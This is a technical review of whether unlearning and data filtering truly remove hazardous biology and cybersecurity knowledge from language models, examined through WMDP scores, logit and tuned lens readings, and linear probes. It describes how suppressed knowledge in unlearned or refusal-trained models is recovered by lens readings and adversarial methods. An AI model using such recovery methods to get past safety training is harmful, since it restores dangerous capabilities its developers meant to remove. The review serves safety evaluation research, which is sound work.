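# Probes and logit lens readings of hazardous knowledge in unlearned and data-filtered language models

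## Suppressed knowledge, absent knowledge and the models compared

Besides training a language model to refuse, developers have two ways to keep it from supplying hazardous knowledge, such as information about dangerous pathogens. They can remove the relevant text from the data before training, which produces a data-filtered model. Or they can train on all the data and then alter the model until it stops giving the answers, which produces an unlearned model.

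A model that suppresses knowledge and a model that never had it can get similar test scores. The usual test is WMDP, a public set of four-option questions on which blind guessing gets about 25%. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied an unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and its score on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%. A similar model that had never been trained on the material might well score about the same. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone. This matters most for models with public weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can alter them again. Researchers therefore also look at the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. A readout is any method that turns those numbers into a guess about what the model knows. The two most common are the linear probe,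 a simple classifier trained on the internal numbers, and the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to numbers from earlier layers.

### Layers, hidden states and weights

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers. In Zephyr-7B the list has 4,096 entries. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an adjustment and adds it:

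$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell$$

Here $f_\ell$ is everything layer $\ell$ adds for that token, and $h_\ell$ is the token's hidden state after the layer. The running sum that carries the hidden state from layer to layer is called the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a large matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. To grade a WMDP question, Li and colleagues compare only the logits for the letters A, B, C and D and count the highest as the answer, so they can grade even a model that would refuse the question in conversation.

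Because layers only add to the residual stream, the hidden state can contain the information that decides the answer many layers before the end. Readouts are meant to detect information that is present in the hidden state but never reaches the output, which can happen, for example, when a later layer cancels it.

A hidden state lasts only while the model is processing a particular text. The weights, which are the numbers inside the layers that training sets, persist, but they contain no list of facts to look up. The weights hold a fact if, on some suitable input, they compute hidden states from which one could work out the fact, and do so because of the training text rather than because the prompt gave the answer away. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses a practical version of this idea. It counts unlearning as failed if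 there is at least one way to recover substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by changing them only with data that has little or nothing to do with the target knowledge. The data has to be restricted in this way because any model can learn a fact from text that states it.

### Suppressed, absent and in between

Suppressed knowledge is knowledge that the weights still hold but the output does not express. Absent knowledge is knowledge the weights do not hold.

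Two models with nearly identical outputs can still differ in what their weights retain, as an experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned the language much faster. A control network, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's weights had therefore kept something from its earlier training that the other two never had. The size of the effect may not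 carry over to hazardous biology, because the models were tiny by current standards (100 million parameters) and a language is not a body of facts, but there too matching outputs would not establish that two models retain the same knowledge.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) states the same gap in terms of information theory. Let $S$ be the sensitive content of an answer. The information about $S$ that an observer can get from the output has an upper bound, which is very small when the decoder (the output end of the model) is insensitive to $S$. The information about $S$ in the hidden states has a lower bound, which depends only on the backbone (the layers beneath the decoder) and stays above zero whatever the decoder does. This result matters most for methods that leave the backbone mostly unchanged. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers and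 found that most left the features of the "forgotten" class intact in the middle layers.

Real models also produce cases that fit neither definition well, because knowledge can be partly damaged. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies this in a small network that reports which attributes are present in an input, where every contribution can be measured. If only the output end can change, suppressing an attribute leaves its internal representation unchanged. If earlier parameters can change too, the representation may weaken. One cause is training the network's other outputs, which can erode the attribute even when no part of the loss involves it. Some damage is therefore a side effect, and its extent is weak evidence of how hard anyone tried to remove the knowledge.

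Something similar may have happened in one of the unlearned language models that Łucki and colleagues tested. Most of their attempts to recover its biology knowledge raised its score from 29.5% to between 40% and 47%, well short of the original 64.4%, and they read this as a sign of deeper unlearning. However, a more extensive attempt recovered everything, so the knowledge may have been harder to reach rather than partly damaged.

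A model can also infer an answer it never read. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) calls the source of such answers latent information, meaning patterns spread through the training data that the model generalises into new statements. A model with a solid grounding in ordinary biology may answer some hazardous questions correctly by reasoning from it. A readout can correctly find those answers even when the filter removed the hazardous documents as intended. Using a readout to check whether the filter missed hazardous documents therefore requires separating inferred answers from remembered ones, and the hidden state does not label them.

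### How unlearning changes a model

Most of the unlearning methods relevant here apply their training loss to either the model's output probabilities or its hidden states.

Write $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. Ordinary training raises this probability for the text in the training set. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs the process backwards on the forget set, the texts whose content is supposed to go. Gradient difference adds a counterweight, a retain set of harmless text on which the model should stay good:

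$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Both terms on the right are the usual prediction loss. Minimising the sum makes the model worse at predicting the forget set and keeps it good at predicting the rest. Prediction loss has no upper limit, so the optimisation keeps raising it on the forget set long after the answer has become improbable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent alone soon ruins the whole model, which then produces gibberish.

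Their remedy, NPO, compares the current probability of the unwanted answer with its probability under the model before unlearning, $\pi_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Differentiating the formula gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r = 1$ and the multiplier is 1, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. The multiplier then shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 1$, it is 0.18 once the answer has dropped to a tenth of its original probability. Łucki and colleagues applied NPO with an added retain term to Zephyr-7B, producing the model that fell to 29.5% on WMDP's biology questions. Its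 score on MMLU, a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects, dropped from 58.1% to 52.1%.

Neither loss includes a term for the hidden states. Training still changes them, because gradients flow back through the layers, but any change that produces the right output probabilities satisfies the loss, even a shallow one. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, classifies gradient ascent as a method intended to remove knowledge rather than only suppress it, but the loss does not guarantee removal.

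RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, is the method that Li and colleagues published together with WMDP, and it works on the hidden states directly. They pick one fairly early layer $\ell$ and draw a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, a vector of length one that stays the same throughout. The forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2\right]$$

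where $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$ in the model under training, $L_x$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$, and $c$ sets how long the target vector is. In words: for every token of hazardous text, move the hidden state towards the same meaningless vector. The retain loss has the same shape but a different target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

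$M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is the hidden state of the same token in the original model, so this loss penalizes changes to the hidden states on harmless text. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. For biology, the forget texts were research papers that the benchmark questions were based on, and the retain texts came from Wikipedia.

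An earlier version of the method steered hidden states towards a "novice-like" direction. Li and colleagues dropped this when they found that the gain came from making the vectors large, regardless of their direction. The later layers cannot properly process the oversized vectors they receive. The method reduces general ability only slightly, with Zephyr-7B's MMLU score falling from 58.1% to 57.1%, but the model's score on MMLU's ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is chance level.

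RMU changes only the MLP weights of layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it. In Zephyr-7B, this leaves 29 of the 32 layers, and any knowledge they hold, unchanged. Li and colleagues concede that their method "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". RMU also scrambles the hidden states that a readout takes as input, so a readout can fail on an RMU model that still holds the knowledge.

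### Data filtering and the reference model

Data filtering removes documents on the target topic before the model is trained. A training corpus contains hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so the filter has to use little compute per document. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter. A keyword search first passes every document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist, which is more than nine in ten. A small text classifier then estimates whether each remaining document concerns the target topic, and the filter removes those that score above a threshold. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document the keyword search flags. The model is then trained from scratch on what is left. Filters sometimes remove harmless documents and sometimes miss hazardous ones. Misses are more serious here because they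 can give the model knowledge that people believe it lacks.

Retraining without the target data is also the standard for unlearning. Zhang and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as a model that behaves as if the forget set had never been in its training data, and by that definition retraining from scratch is the best possible method. *Position* (2026) argues that only methods that aim at this retrained model should be called "unlearning", because lower scores, refusals and overwritten answers are different goals. The standard is sensible because a retrained model can still give some probability to a forbidden answer if the remaining data supports it, and an unlearned model should not have to do better.

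From here on, "reference model" means a comparable model known never to have trained on the target material. Lee and colleagues call such a model an oracle and, like Zhang and colleagues, use "reference model" for the original model *before* unlearning, which is nearly the opposite.

Reference models are scarce because retraining a large model costs about as much as the original training. They are also harder to define for hazardous knowledge. In privacy cases, the forget set is a known list of training examples. For hazardous knowledge, as Lee and colleagues point out, it is a curated collection that represents a topic and need not match any part of the training data, so "the same data minus the forget set" has no exact meaning. The closest available substitute is a pair of models trained the same way except for a topic filter, and O'Brien and colleagues have released several such pairs.

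### What WMDP measures

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the writers asked about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and withdrew questions that experts flagged as sensitive. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the withdrawn biology questions as a private test. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence, though from only one model, that the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge.

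Li and colleagues say that a model with a low WMDP score likely lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but that a high score does not make a model dangerous. They are right to be cautious about high scores, since WMDP tests recall of facts and not the ability to carry out a plan. Their inference from low scores fails when knowledge is suppressed, because a model can then score low while still having the knowledge.

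The RMU model's score of 31.2% is too high to be pure guessing, which on 1,273 questions would land within about 2.4 points of 25% in nineteen cases out of twenty. But the score need not reflect leftover biology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%, so a model with no hazardous knowledge could comfortably beat 25% by using patterns in how people write test questions. A score right at 25% may mean that the model can no longer process the question properly, rather than that it only lacks the knowledge. To limit these shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues cut the biology set to 868 questions, dropping those that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options together and each answer gets its own probability.

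## The logit lens: decoding an answer from an intermediate layer

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, using OpenAI's GPT-2. The lens applies a model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer. It needs no training, so trying it on an unlearned model takes little compute.

For the hidden state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, the formula is

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

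Norm is the model's final rescaling step, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns a hidden state into logits. $p_\ell$ is the model's output when $\ell$ is the last layer, $L$.

Because layers only add to the residual stream, the last hidden state is $h_L = h_\ell + f_{\ell+1} + \dots + f_L$. The logit lens decodes $h_\ell$ and drops the other terms. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni et al., 2026) describes the reading as the output the model would give if the remaining layers added nothing. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan et al., 2026) gives a typical example. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the hidden state of the token "Tower" after layer 20 decodes to "France" first and "Paris" third. Readings from early layers often look unrelated to the prompt, and later ones settle on the final answer.

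Suppose an unlearned model still computes the right answer by layer 20, and altered weights in layer 30 then cancel it. The output is wrong, but a logit lens reading at layer 25 gives the right answer. The logit lens works well for detecting answers suppressed in this way. It is much less useful against a method like RMU, which disturbs the hidden states before the answer becomes readable.

Training also doesn't require intermediate hidden states to be readable through $W_U$, since it scores only the final output. The documentation of *Tuned Lens*, a software package, notes that representations may rotate, shift or stretch from layer to layer. Later layers can adjust for these changes, so the model's output doesn't suffer, but the logit lens reading can become nonsense. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found that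 the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seemed to work, they found its readings hard to interpret because of these changes between layers.

### The tuned lens

Their remedy, the tuned lens, first learns a correction for each layer:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

$A_\ell$ is a square matrix and $b_\ell$ a vector, and *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) gives the usual name for the pair, a "translator". The matrix can rotate and stretch the hidden state, and the vector shifts it. For a model the size of Zephyr-7B, each matrix has about 17 million entries. Training leaves the model itself alone and adjusts only the translators, so as to minimise

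$$\mathrm{KL}(p_L\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_{v} p_L(v)\,\log\frac{p_L(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. This quantity, the KL divergence, measures how far the corrected reading is from the model's final output and is zero when the two are identical.

Training a tuned lens to match the model's final output can make suppressed knowledge harder to find. If the training text includes the forget set and the model no longer gives the answers, the translators are trained to predict outputs without them. A tuned lens trained on general text should mostly learn the change of coordinates between layers, which is what an auditor wants. Fedzechkina and colleagues, for example, trained theirs on part of the Pile, a large general corpus. A null result from a tuned lens is therefore hard to judge without knowing what text the lens was trained on and which model supplied the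 target outputs.

The correction may also matter less in practice than the failures on BLOOM and GPT-Neo suggest. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to predict whether a model had answered a trivia question correctly. The classifier's inputs were a few numbers summarising the lens readings at every layer, such as how uncertain the reading was and how highly it ranked the token the model went on to produce. On the three Llama models used to compare the lenses, accuracy was 77.6% to 78.2% with the logit lens and 77.5% to 77.9% with the tuned lens. Always guessing the more common outcome would have scored between 59% and 70%. This doesn't show that the logit lens is good enough for an audit, because predicting whether an answer is right is easier than reading out the answer, and a trained classifier can make up for some of the distortion that the tuned lens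 corrects.

### Scoring a four-option question

To grade a WMDP question with the lens, researchers compare the logits of A, B, C and D as they do at the output, but compute them from an intermediate hidden state. They repeat this at every layer, which gives one test score per layer.

The comparison uses very little of the hidden state. Softmax doesn't change which logit is highest, and neither does the part of Norm that varies from question to question, which divides the whole vector by one positive number. Ranking the four logits requires only three differences, A minus B, A minus C and A minus D, and each depends on one direction in the space of hidden states. In Zephyr-7B, the choice of letter therefore depends on at most three directions out of 4,096. Information that lies entirely in the other directions cannot affect the score.

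A toy model with three numbers per hidden state makes this concrete. Let the rows of the unembedding matrix for the four answer tokens be

$$w_A = (1,0,0),\quad w_B = (0,1,0),\quad w_C = (-1,0,0),\quad w_D = (0,-1,0)$$

The third entry is always zero, so the third number in the hidden state doesn't affect any of the four logits. Suppose this third number encodes the answer: 3 for A, 1 for B, −1 for C and −3 for D. The first two numbers are 0.2 and 0.1 for every question.

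For a question whose answer is C, the hidden state is $(0.2,\,0.1,\,-1)$. Without normalisation, the logits are 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B, −0.2 for C and −0.1 for D, so the lens gives A. It gives A for every question and so scores 25% if the four letters are equally common, while someone who knew to look at the third number would score 100%.

In the original version of this model, a later layer uses the third number to change the first two. When the third number is −1, the layer adds $(-2,\,0,\,0)$. The hidden state becomes $(-1.8,\,0.1,\,-1)$, the logit of C rises to 1.8, and the model answers correctly. Suppose unlearning then changes this layer so that it adds nothing. The model now outputs A for every question, and the lens gives A at every layer, but the third number still encodes the correct answer. A classifier trained on the correct answers would find it there, but a tuned lens trained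 on this model would not, because it is trained to match the model's output, which no longer depends on the third number.

Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple measured a loss of this kind in real models. They showed vision-language models pictures of coloured shapes and asked them to say in one word whether a particular object was present. They then trained classifiers to predict other facts about the picture from different parts of the models' computation. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a classifier using the best hidden state identified the object's colour with an accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.12 for guessing. A classifier using only the two highest output logits, which in practice belonged to "Yes" and "No", had an accuracy of 0.14.

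Looking at more tokens or more layers recovered most of the loss. Tuned lens readings for the two answer tokens, taken over all layers together, reached 0.62. A few dozen output logits, about as many as the model has layers, reached 0.84. Tuned lens readings from a single intermediate layer were almost always worse than the output logits. The lens can therefore carry a lot of information when researchers train something on readings from many layers or many tokens, but the usual WMDP procedure uses four tokens at one layer, with no training. The colours were in the picture given to these models, and none of the models had undergone unlearning, so the experiment doesn't show how often hazardous knowledge is hidden in this way. It does show that the toy example is plausible. Lincroft and colleagues warn more generally that information the model uses in later layers may never appear in the lens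 as a top-ranked token.

### Facts edited out of a model

The logit lens is more likely to find the answer when the answer can be any word and researchers accept several guesses. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used it this way on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. They removed one fact at a time with methods such as ROME, which edits a model's weights to change its answer to a particular question. They then read the intermediate hidden states through the unembedding matrix and collected the most promising tokens as candidate answers.

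They counted a fact as recovered if it was among $B$ candidates. Over $N$ facts, with correct answers $y_i$ and candidate sets $C_i$, the success rate is

$$\mathrm{AttackSuccess@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[y_i \in C_i\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. They allow several candidates because a secret isn't safe just because it comes with some wrong guesses. Someone who extracts ten phone numbers can try them all.

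With 20 candidates, the lens recovered 38% of the deleted facts, even from models edited to give the answer no probability at the output. This was early evidence that changing what a model outputs can leave traces of the answer in its intermediate layers. But the 38% doesn't exactly measure how much knowledge survived, because if a question asks for a country, 20 plausible guesses will sometimes include the right one even in a model that never knew it. How often this happens depends on the questions, and measuring it would require a reference model.

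Patil and colleagues then extended the editing objective to remove the answer from the intermediate hidden states as well. This reduced the lens's success rate from 38% to 2.4%, with no further damage to the model's other knowledge. But the new defences were less effective against attacks they were not designed for, including one that used only the model's outputs and had recovered 29% of the facts before any defence. The 2.4% is therefore weak evidence that the facts were deleted, since a low lens reading in a model trained to give one mostly shows that the training worked.

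### WMDP before and after unlearning

Łucki and colleagues applied the lens to Zephyr-7B and three altered versions of it: the RMU model, the NPO model, and a model they trained to refuse hazardous questions using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO is a standard method that trains a model to favour one response in a pair over the other. For hazardous questions, the preferred response was one of 80 stock refusals and the rejected one was the correct answer. The DPO model is a useful comparison because refusal training is not expected to remove knowledge.

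They scored every layer and reported the best one. Each cell in the table gives the score at the output, then the score at the best lens layer, both in per cent.

| Model | Biology | Biology, chat format | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4 / 66.2 | 63.5 / 63.5 | 42.6 / 42.7 |
| RMU | 29.9 / 31.8 | 31.7 / 31.7 | 27.7 / 30.0 |
| NPO | 29.5 / 38.6 | 32.5 / 34.7 | 32.7 / 29.6 |
| DPO | 27.9 / 48.2 | 30.0 / 50.7 | 33.5 / 39.2 |

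On biology, the logit lens raised the refusal-trained model's score by 20 points. The model scored near chance at its output, although much of the knowledge could be decoded a few layers earlier. This result is hard to explain unless the model still holds the knowledge.

The paper's text gives 56% for this model, while its table gives 48.2%, and the reviewed version still has this discrepancy. The table's figure is more likely to be right, because it is close to the 50.7% for the same model in chat format and none of the paper's tables contains a lens score of 56%. With either figure, the lens clearly finds suppressed knowledge.

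The NPO result is less certain. A gain of nine points on 1,273 questions is far more than chance would produce, but it shrinks to about two when the same questions come in chat format. On cybersecurity, where Łucki and colleagues trained a separate NPO model, the best lens layer scores three points below the output. With identical prompts, it should score at least as high, because the last layer's lens reading is the output. The gap is probably there because they put an extra instruction before the questions for the lens, telling the model to answer with a letter. Differences of two or three points between output and lens may therefore come from the prompt rather than the layers.

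Picking the best of 32 layers also raises scores slightly. If every layer's answers to the biology questions were random and independent, the best layer would score about 27.5% on average. Neighbouring layers give similar readings, so the real increase is probably smaller.

Allowing for both effects, the RMU model gives a null result. It gains 1.9 points on biology, about the same as the original model's 1.8, and nothing in chat format. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning removes knowledge from the residual stream more effectively than refusal training does. That fairly describes the hidden states on these questions, but not the weights. In the original model, the lens starts giving correct answers at layer 19. RMU scrambles the hidden states by layer 7, so the lens would give a null result whether or not the later layers still held the knowledge. They evidently did, because Łucki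 and colleagues later recovered almost all of the RMU model's score by other means.

The gap between NPO and DPO is harder to interpret, because both losses act on the output probabilities and might be expected to give similar lens readings. Łucki and colleagues also trained the biology NPO model more heavily than the DPO model, with a learning rate ten times as high and three passes over the data instead of two. NPO's lower reading could come from the method, from the heavier training or from both.

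### A near-zero reading after multilingual erasure

A more recent study, *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu, 2026), treats a null lens result as proof of removal. Li and colleagues wanted unlearning in a few languages to carry over to others. They used high-school chemistry as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, and history and law as the material to keep. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on the test questions themselves, in seven languages, to make sure it knew the answers. Then they used English, Spanish and Portuguese text to unlearn the chemistry, with a version of RMU that changes the weights of only one layer.

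The results depended heavily on which layer was changed. Changing layer 2 removed the chemistry answers but badly damaged the model in languages left out of the unlearning. In German, accuracy on history and law fell from 58% to 1%. Changing layer 30 had almost no effect. Layers 9 and 16, in the middle of the network, gave the best results. Chemistry accuracy fell to 2% or less in all seven languages, and the model kept most of its accuracy on history and law.

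To find out whether the knowledge was gone or only hidden, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu measured the probability that the lens gives to the correct answer in intermediate layers. These are their figures for the English chemistry questions:

| Model | Accuracy | Lens probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the questions | 12% | 23.04% |
| After training on the questions | 86% | 29.39% |
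| Unlearned at layer 9 | 2% | 1.50% |
| Unlearned at layer 16 | 0% | 2.41% |
| Unlearned at layer 30 | 86% | 29.42% |

They describe the lens results as "confirming genuine knowledge removal rather than output-level suppression". The same table gives good reason to doubt this.

Learning the answers to the questions raised the reading by only about 6 points from about 23%, and unlearning then lowered it by 28 points, to 1.5%. Most of that drop can't be the loss of those answers, because losing them should only have returned the reading to about 23%.

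A model that has learned to answer with a letter but lacks the knowledge to choose the right one would give each letter about 25%, so a reading of 1.5% for the correct letter must have another explanation. All four letters may have become unlikely. If they were equally likely on average, they would share about 6% of the probability, and the other 94% would go to tokens that don't answer the question. Alternatively, the model may put its probability on the wrong letters and consistently little on the right one, which it could hardly do without information about which one is right.

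The first explanation is more likely, because RMU's random target vector shouldn't favour answer letters when read through the unembedding matrix. The readings must come from hidden states that the unlearning had already disturbed. The table doesn't specify the layer, but it can't be layer 9 in every case. The model unlearned at layer 16 also has a reading near zero, and changing that layer's weights cannot affect a hidden state computed before it.

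The way the model was trained makes it even less plausible that unlearning removed the knowledge. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu adjusted every layer when they trained the model on the questions, but the unlearning changed only one. The other 31 layers still have the adjustments that helped raise accuracy from 12% to 86%. The study's two tests, accuracy and the lens, don't show whether those layers would still produce the answers if they received normal input.

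The untrained model isn't a proper reference model for chemistry either. Its accuracy of 12% is below chance, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected form. The chemistry questions come from MMLU, and Liu and colleagues measured 61% on the whole of MMLU for the closely related Llama-3-8B, so Llama-3.1-8B probably knew a fair amount of chemistry before it was trained on these questions. The 23% is best understood as the reading for a model that had not yet had that training.

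The lens results do show that the disturbance is specific to chemistry. On the English history and law questions, the layer 9 reading was 32.30% before unlearning and 32.16% after. The results are also decent evidence against suppression in the last few layers. If the middle layers were still computing the chemistry answers and only the last few layers were suppressing them, as seems to happen in the refusal-trained Zephyr model, the lens should have decoded some of them. But the results are not good evidence against suppression that starts at the layer Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu edited.

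## Linear probes: what a trained classifier finds in hidden states

The logit lens reads hidden states along directions set by the model's output step. A linear probe learns its directions from labelled examples, so it can find an answer that the lens misses, such as the one stored in the third number of the toy model. But the labels and prompts can also give a probe information that isn't part of the model's knowledge. Most of the difficulty in probing is telling whether a probe's answers come from that knowledge or from the labels and prompts.

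### Training and testing a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's hidden states reveal the answers to four-option questions. They run the model on each question, save the hidden state $h$ of one token after one layer, and record the correct letter. Then they fit a classifier

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

in which $W$ has one row of weights per letter and $b$ has one number per letter. The result $p$ is a probability for each of A, B, C and D. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to raise the probabilities of the correct letters and leaves the model itself alone.

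A linear probe on Zephyr-7B uses 4,096 weights and one constant to score each answer letter. If researchers train it on half of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, they fit those 4,097 numbers to about 636 examples. With so many more adjustable numbers than examples, the probe can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the training questions is therefore uninformative, so researchers score the probe on held-out questions. They usually also penalise large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training set.

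A random split can put one question about a fact in the training set and another in the test set, so the probe can learn the fact from the training label. Holding out whole groups of related questions prevents this. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) does this for probes that detect harmful requests, testing each probe on kinds of prompt that were missing from its training data.

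Researchers also have to choose which token and layer to probe. The last token of the prompt is a common choice because attention can bring in information from the whole question. Tsatsos averages the hidden states of the last eight tokens. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) compares the last token with averages and maxima over the whole text, and with a probe that learns which tokens to weight.

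Early layers rarely contain the answer, so many studies train one probe per layer and report the best result. This slightly inflates the result, as it does with the logit lens. Choosing the layer from the training data alone, as Tsatsos does, avoids this inflation.

Probing studies often report AUC instead of accuracy. For a probe that separates two classes, AUC is the probability that a random member of the first class gets a higher score than a random member of the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on the score threshold chosen to separate the classes.

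A probe needs few examples to detect a simple property. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from as few as one to ten positive examples. Using all the available negative examples, rather than an equal number, raised the best probes' AUC by about 0.05 on average, but it made almost no difference with 50 to 150 positive examples. They warn that spam is an easy concept for a modern model. The correct option in an expert biology question is presumably harder to detect, so a null result from a few hundred questions may only mean that the probe had too little training data.

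They also tested their probes only on cases where the model knew the right answer. The same precaution makes sense for unlearned models, because questions the model could not answer before unlearning only add noise to a search for surviving knowledge. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions, so it knew about 53% of the answers if it guessed at random on the rest.

### Topic, truth and answer

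A probe on hazardous material may be trained to predict the topic of a prompt, the truth of a statement or the answer to a question. These targets are easy to confuse, and a probe for one can succeed on a model where probes for the others would fail.

A topic probe that separates prompts about dangerous viruses from prompts about gardening needs only the words in the prompts. A data-filtered model that was never trained on a hazardous paper still receives the name of the virus as tokens, along with ordinary biology terms that appeared in its harmless training text. It has to carry some of this information in its hidden states to continue the text sensibly. A topic probe should therefore work well on a model with no hazardous knowledge, and its success is no evidence that the filter missed anything.

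A truth probe classifies complete statements as true or false. To work on new statements, it must rely on a difference between true and false ones that is much the same across subjects. If the false statements in a dataset sound slightly less plausible than the true ones, the probe can learn plausibility instead of truth, and a model may represent plausibility without knowing the facts.

An answer probe predicts the correct option of a multiple-choice question from the model's hidden state. If the correct letter varies at random between questions, the topic alone doesn't help the probe. The hidden state has to encode the correct option in a similar way for every question. Of the probe targets, this is the closest to what an auditor of hazardous knowledge wants to measure, though a model can rule out wrong options without that knowledge if they are implausible.

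A successful answer probe doesn't prove that the model knows the answer, because a hidden state may preserve most of the prompt. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if the hidden state preserves everything, a flexible enough probe with enough training data could learn any task from it. The knowledge would then be in the probe, just as a virologist who answered the questions from the text alone would be using their own knowledge. Using a linear probe reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

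### Control tasks, random weights and word counts

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using hidden states from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising which word goes with which label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

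$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the neural network did nearly as well on meaningless labels, its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents than the linear probe's 97.2%.

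Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe that memorises.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the remedy for probes whose accuracy comes from their own learning rather than from the hidden states, but earlier papers had criticised it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is memorisation. *Probing via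 Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a control score depends only on the probe. If it did, the probe should learn the random labels equally well from any hidden states.

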